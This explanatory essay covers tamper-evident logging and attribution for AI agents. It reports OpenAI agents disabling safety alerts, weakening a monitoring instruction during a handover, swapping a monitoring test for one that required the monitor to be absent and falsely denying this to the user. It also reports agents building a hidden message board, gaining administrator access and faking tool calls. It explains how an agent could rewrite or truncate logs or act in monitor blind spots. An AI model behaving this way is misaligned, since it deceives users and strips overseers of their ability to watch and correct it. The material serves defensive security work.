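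Even with those limits, an agent that can submit entries can submit false ones. The recorder should assign the time and run identifier itself, and mark whether it observed each action or only received an entry about it. Deletion should follow a fixed schedule that no single person can bring forward, and the people who run the agents should not also administer the log. Cryptographic methods can make tampering by insiders detectable.

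Operators also have to decide whether an agent can keep working when the recorder breaks down or runs out of space. Letting it continue leaves a gap in the log, and an agent might be able to cause such a gap. But if agents have to stop, a full disk halts everyone's work. Stopping seems right for agents with powerful permissions and excessive for the rest.

The permission to change settings is the easiest to overlook, and two cases at OpenAI in October 2026 depended on it. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* dates the first to 3 October and says it involved an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* gives a fuller account. A researcher had asked the agent to build evaluation tasks from employee feedback on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and told it not to post anything there.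 When the program that monitors agents for misbehaviour stalled, the agent at first concluded that the instruction did not cover automatic safety alerts. A subagent, a helper handling part of the work, agreed and warned against silencing them. The agent then changed its mind and ordered the alerts turned off. The subagent emptied the lists of people who receive them and set results to be saved only if the alerts were suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received an alert, and the agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

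In the other case, on 6 October, a user asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to copy the code for serving a model from an existing example, without changing the user's tools. Another agent had already told Astra never to disable the monitor. When Astra passed the job to a subagent, it weakened this instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the example, and both agents took the phrase as permission to drop the monitor. The change removed the monitor and replaced a test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. Astra reported the work as finished. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said no.

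OpenAI says it does not "yet have a satisfying explanation". It is considering whether the models fail to understand why monitoring matters or have a tendency to evade it. To find out, it plans to run paired evaluations, restart agents from the same point and compare how they continue, and examine the models' internal activity. Much of what happened looks like ordinary misreading: one instruction was taken too broadly, and another was weakened in a handover. The false denial is harder to explain as misreading, because both agents had treated the looser wording as permission to drop the monitor.

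Because of the Sol agent's change, OpenAI missed a warning but kept the findings, which someone could still read later. The Astra agent's change would have left later work through the new code unmonitored. OpenAI could reconstruct both agents' decisions step by step, so records of the agents evidently survived. Neither episode received the highest severity rating, the only one that pages the security team at once, and no automatic system stopped either run. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI listed no outside parties as affected.

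OpenAI has also seen several cases in which an agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off. Monitoring still covered the agent but not the workload it had launched, so it clearly failed to be "always invoked".

OpenAI's first remedy is an update to Auto-Review, a reviewer it requires for all internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Auto-Review now has specific instructions to detect and block attempts to disable monitoring. OpenAI also plans to require a monitoring safety case, a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of workload. It plans to automatically terminate any workload that doesn't meet this requirement.

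Automatic termination is the more promising of these plans. More detailed instructions still leave the outcome dependent on the judgement of Auto-Review, which was already supposed to block attempts to get around security measures. If the system that runs workloads terminates any that lack a monitor, it no longer matters what an agent wrote in the code or how it read a phrase like "as appropriate". This works only if agents can't edit that system too.

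### How long to keep the data

A record is useful only if it still exists when somebody discovers the problem. Suppose Dana's token lasts 90 days, someone misuses it on the last day, and the firm notices 60 days later. Investigators then need the log entry from when the token was issued, 150 days earlier. The 30-day default that Ezell and colleagues reported for Anthropic would be far too short. If a customer's agreement provides for no storage, the customer has to keep its own record because the model company won't have one.

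How long an entry is kept should therefore depend on how long the artifact lasts. An operator can add the time the artifact stays usable to the longest plausible delay before discovery, then leave some margin for the investigation. The nightly job has no expiry date, so the entry recording its creation should be kept at least as long as the job exists. Keeping everything that long would be wasteful, but a short index entry with the time, run, account and artifact takes up very little space. The firm could keep the index for years and the full content for months. Once anyone suspects an incident, the firm should stop deleting anything that might be related.

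Where logs are stored also matters. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that had remote access to its user's computer and changed the system until the computer was unusable. A log kept only on that computer would have been hard to retrieve when someone needed it.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The log must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and oversee its operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the period.

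None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A coding agent like Dana's would usually fall outside both groups. Keeping logs for six months would have been enough for her token, with about a month to spare. But Article 12 contains no rule on where the recorder sits or whether the system can edit its own log, so a company could probably comply and still have a log that an agent can rewrite.

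### The American guidance of October 2026

US agencies have published more detailed technical guidance, but it is voluntary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published on 16 October 2026 by NIST (the US standards institute), the NSA (signals intelligence) and CISA (cybersecurity), sets out ten practices. It uses "super intelligence" to mean the most advanced AI systems. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and it may also apply to those that deploy them.

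The agencies advise operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This is the best argument for keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach, because a log that is safe only until an agent finds a misconfigured permission will not stay safe for long. The agencies also recommend giving agents only the access their tasks need, discarding infrastructure after one use, and routing any necessary network access through a monitored gateway. Operators should map the ways an agent could persist or communicate without authorisation, especially any channel for running a model unmonitored.

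If the operator discards a machine after each run, anything stored only on that machine is lost, so the operator needs a log kept elsewhere.

The document's central definition is of a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. If a prompt injection caused the action, the agencies count it as instructed and do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. An operator who recorded the agent's actions but not its inputs may therefore be unable to tell whether it had a control incident. The agencies also define near-misses, and records of blocked attempts will often be the only evidence of them.

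Separate practices cover securing the monitors and collecting and retaining evidence. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices call for shutdown policies that apply when monitors fail or someone tampers with them, and for preserving model weights and environments as far as an investigation needs them. Preserving these is a sensible addition to keeping logs, because an investigator can't replay a run without the model. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* adds that the practices ask for tamper-resistant logs, reliable timestamps and records of refused actions. It is an Arabic summary of an article sponsored by a security vendor, but its account fits the rest of the guidance.

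### Finding gaps by comparing records

According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies also want operators to check that logging works before they restart agents after an incident. A single log is little help with this, because it doesn't show which actions went unrecorded. Comparing logs from two independent recorders can expose gaps in either one.

Suppose a firm uses two recorders to count connections to outside services. In one week, recorder A, in the tool gateway, captures 900 connections, and recorder B, in the operating system, captures 800. The firm matches the entries by time, run and destination and finds 760 connections in both logs. Another 140 appear only in A and 40 only in B, so the firm knows of 940 connections in all.

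Ecologists have a method for estimating how many events both recorders missed, called capture–recapture. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see what share of a new catch carries the mark. Here, A captured 760 of the 800 connections in B's log, or 95%. If A also captured 95% of all connections, its 900 entries imply a total of about 947:

N̂ = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (900 × 800) / 760 ≈ 947

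where n₁ and n₂ are the two counts and m is the number of connections in both. Only about seven connections would be missing from both logs, and the combined coverage would be over 99%.

The estimate assumes that the recorders miss events independently of each other, and an agent that evades both recorders violates this assumption. If the agent made another 300 connections by a route that neither recorder covers, the true total would be about 1,247 and the combined coverage about 75%. But the figures of 900, 800 and 760 would not change, so the formula would still give 947. The method estimates how many events the recorders missed by chance among those they could have captured, so it leaves out events that neither could capture.

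Less drastic avoidance also lowers the estimate, because the overlap between the logs grows when the recorders tend to miss the same events. Suppose there were 1,000 connections, of which A captured 900 and B captured 800. If they missed events independently, 720 connections would be in both logs and 20 in neither. If 760 are in both instead, 60 are in neither, and the estimate is 947, which is 53 too low.

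Errors in matching, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If slightly different clocks keep the firm from matching 38 of the 760 pairs, the overlap falls to 722 and the estimate rises to 997. The estimate can also be too high when the operator designed each recorder to cover what the other misses, which is otherwise a good idea. So the estimate of 947 is a useful check for accidental gaps, but it gives very little information about an agent that is trying to stay out of the logs.

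The 180 unmatched entries are more useful than the estimate, because the firm can check why each one is missing from the other log. Many will have an ordinary explanation, such as a short outage or a tool that one recorder doesn't cover. In Dana's case, the operating system's log would show a process starting every night with no matching tool call, because the job that her agent's run created was starting it. Entries with no such explanation are the ones to investigate first.

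It helps to add a record that the agent and its operator can't easily alter, such as the code host's own log or a cloud provider's bill. The recorders also need separate storage and administrators, because two logs that one account can delete are not independent, even if different software produces them.

### When the agent chooses the gap

CNA, a Singapore news outlet, reported on 22 October 2026 that researchers in a pilot review by METR had estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring. METR and Redwood Research assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it during the review, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In November, OpenAI stated that it now monitors all internal deployments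 that use tools. The estimate therefore describes a system that has since changed, though the claim of full coverage is OpenAI's own.

Traffic outside monitoring may still have gone into a log, in which case an investigator could read it later. For catching misconduct as it happens, however, eligibility is a ceiling. Take the lower figure and suppose that the monitor detects 95% of the bad acts that it reviews. If the agent's bad acts are spread evenly over all traffic, the share that the monitor catches is

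0.75 × 0.95 ≈ 0.71

or 71%. With 94% coverage it would be 89%. An agent that commits three such acts, each with an independent 71% chance of detection, would get caught at least once about 98% of the time, which sounds comfortable.

If the agent commits all its bad acts in the uncovered quarter, the monitor catches none of them, however many there are. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% does not change that, though it raises the share caught from 71% to 74% when bad acts are spread evenly. Operators who can fund only one improvement should usually choose broader coverage, beginning with the places where agents hold credentials or can start other programs.

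The worst case requires the agent to know where the gap is or to make one. The July agents spent days trying to learn how an imagined scorer worked, so such an effort is plausible, even if their success was limited. METR's pilot found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. OpenAI says it has since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim. The October cases suggest that agents can also open a gap without looking for one, since those agents removed or weakened monitoring during ordinary engineering work.

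### Privacy and cost

A complete log of an agent's work also records the people around it in detail, including their messages, their customers' data, the documents the agent opened for them, and often their passwords. A thief who obtains the log may get more than they would from any single system the agent used. The loss of privacy and the risk of theft are more serious objections to recording everything than the cost of storage.

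Storage is fairly cheap because most of the data is text. Lebanon24 relays a vendor's figure that coding agents requested about 1.28 million commands over four weeks, in response to roughly 132,000 prompts. If each command and its output took up 10 kilobytes, the total would be about 13 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Recording operating-system events and screenshots can multiply that many times over, but for most companies the cost would still be modest.

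The expense comes from reviewing the log. Zhang and colleagues measured this on 149 test runs from a public benchmark. When a language model reviewed every action, it used an average of 8.15 reviews and 47,800 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per run, and detected 81.5% of the harmful runs. When the model reviewed only the actions flagged by a set of simple rules, the average fell to 2.33 reviews and 14,600 tokens, and detection fell to 72.8%.

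False alarms in that test halved, from 11.8% to 5.9% of the harmless runs, but this result looks fragile. On a separate set of 33 harmless runs, the same rules produced false alarms in 24.2%. The benchmark also used replays of older models, which had no reason to avoid rules that didn't exist when they ran. An agent that knew the rules could look for actions they don't cover, which is a smaller version of the coverage problem.

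These savings come entirely from reviewing less, since the system still logs every event. That seems better than logging less, because an operator can review a skipped event later only if the system recorded it.

Perhaps the most useful way to protect privacy is to run the agent in a separate virtual machine, so that the recorder captures only the agent's work. A recorder on Dana's laptop would also capture her private browsing. The firm can also encrypt the content of log entries and require a second person's approval to open it, while leaving the index available for routine checks. It can replace each password or token with a fixed label, so that investigators can follow a credential through the log without being able to use it.

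Operators who still want to record less should be careful about what they drop. Zhang and colleagues shorten ordinary tool output, such as fetched web pages, before the reviewing model reads it, but keep everything that agents wrote in full. That is reasonable for a quick review, but doing the same in a stored log could remove the one page that carried a malicious instruction. A firm reluctant to store other people's text might keep such pages for a few weeks, then replace each with an entry recording the address and the time.

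## Making altered or missing log entries detectable

Keeping a log out of an agent's reach protects it only until the agent gets into the system that stores it, as the July agents did with the system that hosted their message board. Cryptography lets someone else check later whether a log still contains what the recorder wrote, although it doesn't keep an intruder out.

### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

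A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice for logs, produces 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing one character gives an unrelated hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover data from its hash except by guessing.

Storing a hash next to each log entry does little good, because an agent that changes the entry can also compute a matching hash. A message authentication code (MAC) depends on a secret key as well as the data, so an agent without the key can't produce a valid code for a changed entry. But the same key creates and checks the codes, so anyone who can check a MAC can also forge one. A digital signature avoids this by using a private key for signing and a public key for checking, though it takes more computation.

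### The hash chain

A hash chain ties each entry to all the earlier ones. If rᵢ is the *i*-th entry, the recorder stores with it

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

where H is the hash function and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous entry. If someone changes entry 40, h₄₀ no longer matches. Correcting h₄₀ makes h₄₁ wrong, and so on to the end of the log. Swapping two entries or removing one from the middle breaks the chain in the same way.

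The prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* uses a chain like this, starting from a fixed value, "GENESIS". A checking program recomputes every hash and reports the position of the first mismatch. This catches a careless edit or a damaged file. But an agent that can write to the whole log can change entry 40 and recompute every later hash, because everything it needs is in the file. The checking program would then find no mismatch. *AuditWeave* (2026) describes a software library that recorded about 44,600 chained events per second on one processor core. At that rate, an agent could rebuild a chain of a million entries in about 22 seconds.

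Replacing the plain hash with a MAC helps if the agent doesn't have the key. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), a paper on agents that work in long loops, gives a short proof. Each MAC covers the entry's number, its content and the previous MAC. If an attacker without the key presents a changed log that passes the check, the first entry that differs from the original must have a valid MAC for a combination of number, content and previous MAC that the recorder never processed. The attacker must therefore have forged that MAC. The proof covers edits and reordering, but not the removal of entries from the end. It also doesn't apply once an agent has taken over the recorder, because the recorder holds the key.

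### Copies in other hands

The simplest remedy is for the recorder to regularly send its latest hash to someone the agent can't influence, such as an outside auditor or a customer. Each hash covers the whole log up to that point. An agent that later rewrites entry 40 can make the chain consistent again, but its h₇₀₀ will differ from the one the auditor holds. The auditor doesn't need to see any entries until there is a dispute.

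Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, recommend that the logging machine report to a trusted machine more often when the operator expects more frequent takeovers. If the connection is always available, fast and secure, they recommend sending each entry as soon as it is created. Most agents that run in data centres have such a connection, so their operators can usually do this. The hashes are still useful because the operator may control the receiving machine, and an outsider may have reason to doubt the operator.

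Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that logging machines record each other's latest hashes in their own logs. An intruder who wants to rewrite one log without detection then has to rewrite the other as well. This costs a firm with dozens of agents almost nothing, but it adds little protection if one administrator password gives access to all the logging machines.

### Keys that nobody can recover

Outside copies don't protect entries written between the last copy and the takeover. Forward-secure logging protects those entries by limiting what an attacker can do with a stolen key. The recorder regularly uses a one-way function to compute a new key from the old one, then destroys the old one. Someone who steals the current key can compute all the later keys but none of the earlier ones. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001) gives formal definitions and constructions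 for forward security.

In Bellare and Yee's logging scheme the key changes after a set period. In Schneier and Kelsey's it changes after every entry:

Aᵢ₊₁ = H(Aᵢ)

Zᵢ = MAC(Aᵢ, hᵢ)

Aᵢ is the key for entry *i*, and Zᵢ is the tag that the recorder stores with that entry. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the initial key, A₀, from which it can compute every later key and check every tag.

The recorder registers A₀ with the trusted machine before starting work. The trusted machine then has a record that a log must exist, so an agent can't delete the whole file and pretend that nobody started one. When the log is finished, the recorder writes a closing entry and destroys its last key. If a log has no closing entry, something interrupted it.

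All of this depends on no copies of old keys surviving, which is hard to guarantee. If the recorder runs in a virtual machine and the operator saved a snapshot at entry 300, the snapshot contains A₃₀₀. An agent that finds the snapshot can forge every tag from entry 300 on. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025), which presents a fast system logger called Nitro, considers attackers who extract keys from memory through indirect signals, and claims only partial protection against them.

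The machine that checks the tags also needs protection, since anyone who has A₀ can forge the entire log. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key methods so that an auditor can verify entries without being able to forge them.

### Entries missing from the end

Forward-secure tags don't stop an agent from cutting off the end of the log. A tag covers only the entries up to its position, so a log that stops at entry 720 looks valid even if the recorder wrote 750. Ma and Tsudik (2008), in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, call this a truncation attack. They note that an intruder would want to delete the most recent entries, which date from just before the break-in. They found that neither Schneier and Kelsey's scheme nor Bellare and Yee's could resist the attack while the entries were still on the compromised machine.

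Their remedy is a single tag for the whole log:

μᵢ = H(μᵢ₋₁, MAC(Aᵢ, rᵢ))

After each entry, the recorder computes a new combined tag and erases the previous one, along with the entry's individual MAC. To shorten the log to 720 entries, an agent would need μ₇₂₀, the combined tag for those entries, which has been erased and can't be recomputed without the old keys. A verifier can therefore only accept or reject the log as a whole.

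However, nobody can check a single entry without processing the entire log. Keeping the individual MACs would allow spot checks, but it would also let anyone assemble a valid combined tag for a shortened log, so Ma and Tsudik needed a modified scheme for that case. They also built a version with signatures that anyone can check, but it was slow. On a laptop of the time, the fastest of three variants took 5.6 milliseconds to sign an entry and 21 seconds to check 10,000 of them. The slowest took 30 milliseconds and five and a half minutes. *Accountability of Things* (2023), a paper on logging for smart devices, describes another truncation-resistant scheme with similar drawbacks, including slow verification and no way to check individual entries.

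An intruder may also be able to make the loss look like an accident, because a machine that crashes can lose its latest entries too. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) reports that Blass and Noubir showed every secure logging system of their day was vulnerable to attacks that exploit this. One countermeasure, a system called SLiC, encrypts the entries and shuffles their order in the file, which makes the recent ones hard to pick out. Operators without such a system should at least treat an unexplained crash of the recorder as a possible attack.

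### A takeover after entry 750

Suppose the recorder at Dana's firm sends its latest hash to an outside auditor after every 100 entries. An agent takes over the recorder just after entry 750, so the latest hash the auditor has is h₇₀₀. The table shows what the agent can do without being detected.

| Protection | Entries 1–700 | Entries 701–750 | Entries after 750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain alone | Rewrite or remove | Rewrite or remove | Invent |
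| Chain and outside copies | Nothing | Rewrite or remove | Invent |
| Chain, copies and forward-secure tags | Nothing | Cut off the end, but not rewrite | Invent |
| Copies and a combined forward-secure tag | Nothing | Nothing | Invent |

The copies reduce the exposed part of the log from 750 entries to 50, but those 50 are probably the most important because they may show how the agent got into the recorder. If the agent rewrites them and lets the log continue, the recorder will send the auditor a hash of the false version at entry 800, and later checks against that hash will confirm the false version. Sending a copy every 20 entries would leave only entries 741 to 750 exposed.

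With forward-secure tags, the keys for entries 701 to 750 are gone, so the agent can't write replacements. It can cut the log off at entry 720, but it can't continue from there because the key for entry 721 is gone. If the recorder reports only after every 100 entries, the auditor can't tell whether it has been stopped or is just idle. If it reported every minute, even when nothing had happened, the auditor would quickly notice a missing report.

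The checker also has to verify every tag. Ma and Tsudik describe an attack that works if the checker verifies only the last one. The agent rewrites entries 701 to 750, leaves their tags invalid, and adds entry 751 with a valid tag made from the key it captured. The trusted machine detects the changes only when it receives the full log and tests the tags one by one.

Nothing in the table protects the entries after 750. As Schneier and Kelsey observe, a machine under an attacker's control writes whatever the attacker wants. The log also doesn't show when the takeover happened, because entry 751 can look just as valid as entry 750. Investigators have to date the takeover from other evidence, and until they do, they should be careful with every entry from the period when it could have happened.

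### Short proofs and witnesses

A hash chain is awkward when an outsider wants to check one entry in a long log, because connecting that entry to the latest hash requires data about every entry after it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that such a proof could take 800 megabytes for a log of 80 million events, while their own system needed 3 kilobytes.

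A Merkle tree keeps inclusion proofs short. The recorder hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, the root. In a log of eight entries, the inclusion proof for entry 3 consists of three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8 together. The checker hashes entry 3, combines it with these three hashes in order, and compares the result with the root.

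The number of hashes in the proof grows with the number of levels in the tree. A log of 2²⁰ entries, or 1,048,576, has 20 levels, so the proof takes up

20 × 32 = 640 bytes

Doubling the length of the log adds only one more hash.

An agent's log gets a new root whenever it grows, and the auditor needs to know that the new root still covers the same old entries. Crosby and Wallach's history tree provides a consistency proof for this. Suppose the auditor holds a root from when the log had three entries, and the log now has seven. The logger sends five hashes: one for entries 1 and 2 together, one each for entries 3 and 4, one for entries 5 and 6 together, and one for entry 7. The auditor can rebuild the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all five. If both match the published roots, the first three entries have not changed. Their prototype handled 1,750 events a second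 on one processor core, or 10,500 when it left the signing to other hardware.

An operator, or an agent that controls the log server, might still show the auditor one version of the log and a customer another. Each version would be consistent with its own past, so the proofs for each would succeed. The auditor and the customer can discover this only by comparing roots. Crosby and Wallach therefore require everyone who adds an entry to pass the new signed root to the auditors immediately, and they assume that at least one auditor is honest. They also write that "tamper-evidence requires auditing," since a change will go unnoticed if nobody asks for proofs.

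Certificate Transparency uses public logs of this kind for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. According to *Right to History* (2026), it now protects billions of certificates. Some newer logs also use cosigning, in which several independent witnesses check each root and sign it before anyone relies on it. An operator then needs the witnesses' help to show different people different versions of the log.

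### Systems built for agents

Several groups have applied these methods to agents since late 2025. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine most of them. Their recorder chains every event, builds a Merkle tree for each batch of 100, and links each batch to the previous one:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)

Mₜ is the root of the tree for batch *t*. The recorder publishes only Rₜ, which it writes to a public blockchain (a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain). Each event has fields for what the model proposed, which rules and people approved it, what ran, what changed, and which agent or document prompted it. By design, the format excludes the model's reasoning.

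The threat model is an attacker who takes over the agent's machine and then edits, deletes or reorders log entries, or shows different people different histories. As in Schneier and Kelsey's work, the system protects only the entries the recorder wrote before the takeover.

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per recorded event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging in the same test. They report the totals as overhead, but the increase over plain logging is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, part of which comes from the richer format. Every hundredth event takes longer, up to about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder has to close the batch and prepare a blockchain transaction. *AuditWeave* reports that chained recording takes about 22 microseconds per event. That is 93 times as long as its baseline, which only adds an item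 to a list in memory and so takes almost no time. A call to a model usually takes thousands of times longer than chained recording, so speed is not a good reason to leave a log unprotected.

The tampering tests are less conclusive than they look. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them, missing only the last event, which has no successor. Adding the Merkle trees exposed them at all ten. However, an attacker that recomputed the later hashes would have defeated the chain at every position, so these tests must have used a less thorough attacker. The test with two competing histories is closer to what a capable agent would attempt, and only the version with the blockchain detected the competing histories, at all ten positions. Most of the workload was synthetic, with only 38 events from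 real agent runs, and the experiments included no alternative such as a signed summary or a timestamping service.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a separate component that holds an agent's credentials and signs each call to an outside service. The component records every call it allows or refuses and signs the records with its own key. Each call also carries the latest hash of the chain, so every service the agent uses receives a copy. If one entry in five were such a call and the services kept the hashes, the exposed part of the log in the 750-entry example would shrink from 50 entries to about five. The component also sends a regular signed message, so stopping it leaves a visible gap. The log labels actions that need no credential, such as editing a local file, as coming from the agent's own software.

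In Sello, the protocol proposed in *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the outside service writes the record. It signs a receipt for each call, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log that witnesses cosign. Sello is designed for an attacker who controls both the agent and the company that runs it. Few other designs address such a strong attacker. Of the seven earlier receipt systems that Figuera describes, only Signet has the receiving service sign with its own key. In the others, the agent, its platform or a component on the operator's side signs the receipt.

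The receipts contain hashes of the input and output rather than the text, so an owner who no longer has the text can't reconstruct it. Sello also fails if every service colludes with the operator. The more immediate problem is that services currently have no reason to issue receipts, as Figuera acknowledges, and a service that issues none leaves no trail.

### Witnesses, write-once storage, hardware and ledgers

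To protect a log, an operator needs something that an attacker on the recorder's machine can't change. There are four main options.

| Option | Main advantage | What investigators must trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside witnesses | Cheap, and independent of the operator | At least one honest witness, and someone who checks | Keep hashes, not entries |
| Write-once storage | Prevents deletion as well as exposing it | The device and the people who run it | Some products enforce the rule only in software |
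| Trusted hardware | Shows which program wrote the log | The hardware and the keys that vouch for it | Preserves false input as readily as true input |
| Public ledger | Parties need not agree on a witness in advance | That the ledger remains available | Costs money, and keeps hashes, not entries |

Write-once storage is the only one of these designed to stop an intruder from destroying entries. Schneier and Kelsey stress that cryptography alone can't do this, but writable CDs and paper printouts can. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who pursued a computer intruder in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Modern write-once products often use ordinary disks and rely on software to block changes, so an insider with full permissions and physical access may be able to bypass them.

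Trusted hardware runs a program in a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. According to *AI Identity* (2026), it can also provide remote attestation, which is cryptographic proof of which program is running. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, which uses trusted hardware to build its log inside a virtual machine's protected memory. Omega records when agents start and stop, which models and tools they call, and which requests the rules reject. It sends users the relevant part of the log along with their results.

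A public ledger is most useful when two organisations disagree about what an agent did and never agreed on a witness. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, a large public blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They concede that a chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service or transparency log may be better for parties that have already agreed on an auditor. Their experiments therefore give most companies little reason to use a blockchain.

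Dana's firm would probably do best to send entries to write-once storage immediately, under an administrator who doesn't run the agents, and to give an outside party the latest hash every few minutes. If the storage fails or the administrator is dishonest, the hash will still show that something changed, but it can't restore the missing entries.

An operator can delete old data for privacy and still keep its logs tamper-evident. Agent Flight Recorder chains short records that contain only a hash of each event's content, and stores the content separately in encrypted form. The operator can therefore delete the text of an email after a few months without breaking the chain. It should add a random value to short items before hashing them, because otherwise someone could recover a phone number by hashing every possible one. Crosby and Wallach's design lets a logger delete whole entries under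 an agreed rule and then prove that it deleted nothing else.

### An unchanged entry can still be false

All these methods compare a log with its own past, so they can show that an entry hasn't changed since the recorder wrote it, but not whether it was true. A hash chain would have preserved the false tool calls from July exactly as the agents faked them. Crosby and Wallach make the same point about their own design, in which a malicious client can insert "garbage" that the log then protects like any other entry.

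An intact chain also doesn't show that the recorder captured every action. Suppose an agent runs ten commands and two of them bypass the recorder. The log will contain eight entries, numbered one to eight, with no gap and no broken hash. Sequence numbers can reveal that a recorded entry was removed, but these two commands were never recorded. Regular signed messages don't help either, since they show only that the recorder was running. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals for this reason.

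Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that trusted hardware could make the recorder harder to bypass, though they have not built such a system. If all tool calls had to pass through a gateway with remote attestation, an outsider could confirm that the gateway was running the published program and not a version with its recording switched off. An agent could still find a route around the gateway, or someone could steal the key used to sign the hardware's attestations.

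*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) says that to support a claim that its logs are "complete and tamper-proof", a company needs an outside party to hold a checkpoint to test the chain against. The company must also compare the log with a record that the agent doesn't write, checking that every entry in each has a match in the other. Even then, the evidence doesn't show that nobody could tamper with the log, so it supports only a weaker claim.

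An entry can also be genuine and complete but too vague to identify anyone. A perfect chain would preserve the entry about deploy-bot's token, but that entry still wouldn't show who was using the shared account.

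## Tying each action to one agent and one responsible person

The code host had no way to tell deploy-bot's eight users apart, so better logging would not have shown who was using the account. The fix has to start with the users' credentials.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) defines authentication as confirming who a caller is, and authorisation as determining what that caller may do. Delegation means giving someone else part of one's authority, as Dana does when she lets an agent change her firm's code. South and colleagues want outside services to be able to verify that a caller is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has the permissions it needs.

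A shared account lets a service authorise a request without establishing who made it. The code host checks deploy-bot's credential, confirms that deploy-bot may create tokens, and creates one without authenticating the person or program making the request.

### The shared credential at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents got their software packages from an internal repository, a copy of a commercial product called Artifactory. OpenAI reports that many research workloads shared one credential for the repository by design. That credential was all the agents needed to build an early message board in May 2026, because it let them leave notes that other agents could read.

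Heavy use by agents made the repository unavailable on 4 July, and responders then found that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, nearly eight weeks after the first known message.

Until then, the credential on a request identified the source as a research workload, but not which one. Responders who followed up an alert on 27 June traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, but such an evaluation can involve thousands of runs. Nobody can revoke a shared credential for just one run. OpenAI had intended its network controls to prevent "insufficient attribution", among other risks.

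Removing the credential did not solve the problem, because agents could still read parts of the rebuilt repository without one, and anyone could post under any name on the message board the agents set up there on 8 July. An anonymous request is no easier to attribute than one from a shared account, so an operator that withdraws a shared credential needs to replace it with separate ones.

The outside investigators therefore had to work out from transcripts which agent wrote each message. Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra drew a random sample of 100 messages and searched the transcripts for the action that created each one. Until their third visit to OpenAI, they weren't sure that a name on the board always referred to the same agent. They received a larger set of transcripts on that visit, which let them trace almost any message to its author. The transcripts didn't give times for individual actions,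 so the investigators had to estimate them.

This worked because OpenAI had kept the transcripts and most messages are distinctive. It would work much less well for a package download, because thousands of runs may make identical requests.

### A separate identity for every run

According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates them. One identity per agent can be too broad, since a firm could register its coding agent once and use that identity for every run. For attribution, each run needs its own identifier, which the system that launches the run should assign and never reuse.

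The separate account or container that makes operating-system logs traceable to a run also helps distinguish the agent's actions from a person's. NIST warns that an agent working under a person's local account can impersonate that person, as happened with Dana's Git settings.

The next step is to give the run credentials that expire soon and that only it can use. Many services accept bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), an existing standard, also requires the caller to prove that it has a particular private key, so a copied token alone is useless. A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential. An eleven-minute run needs one that lasts perhaps 15 minutes rather than 90 days, and the launching system can renew it if the work takes longer.

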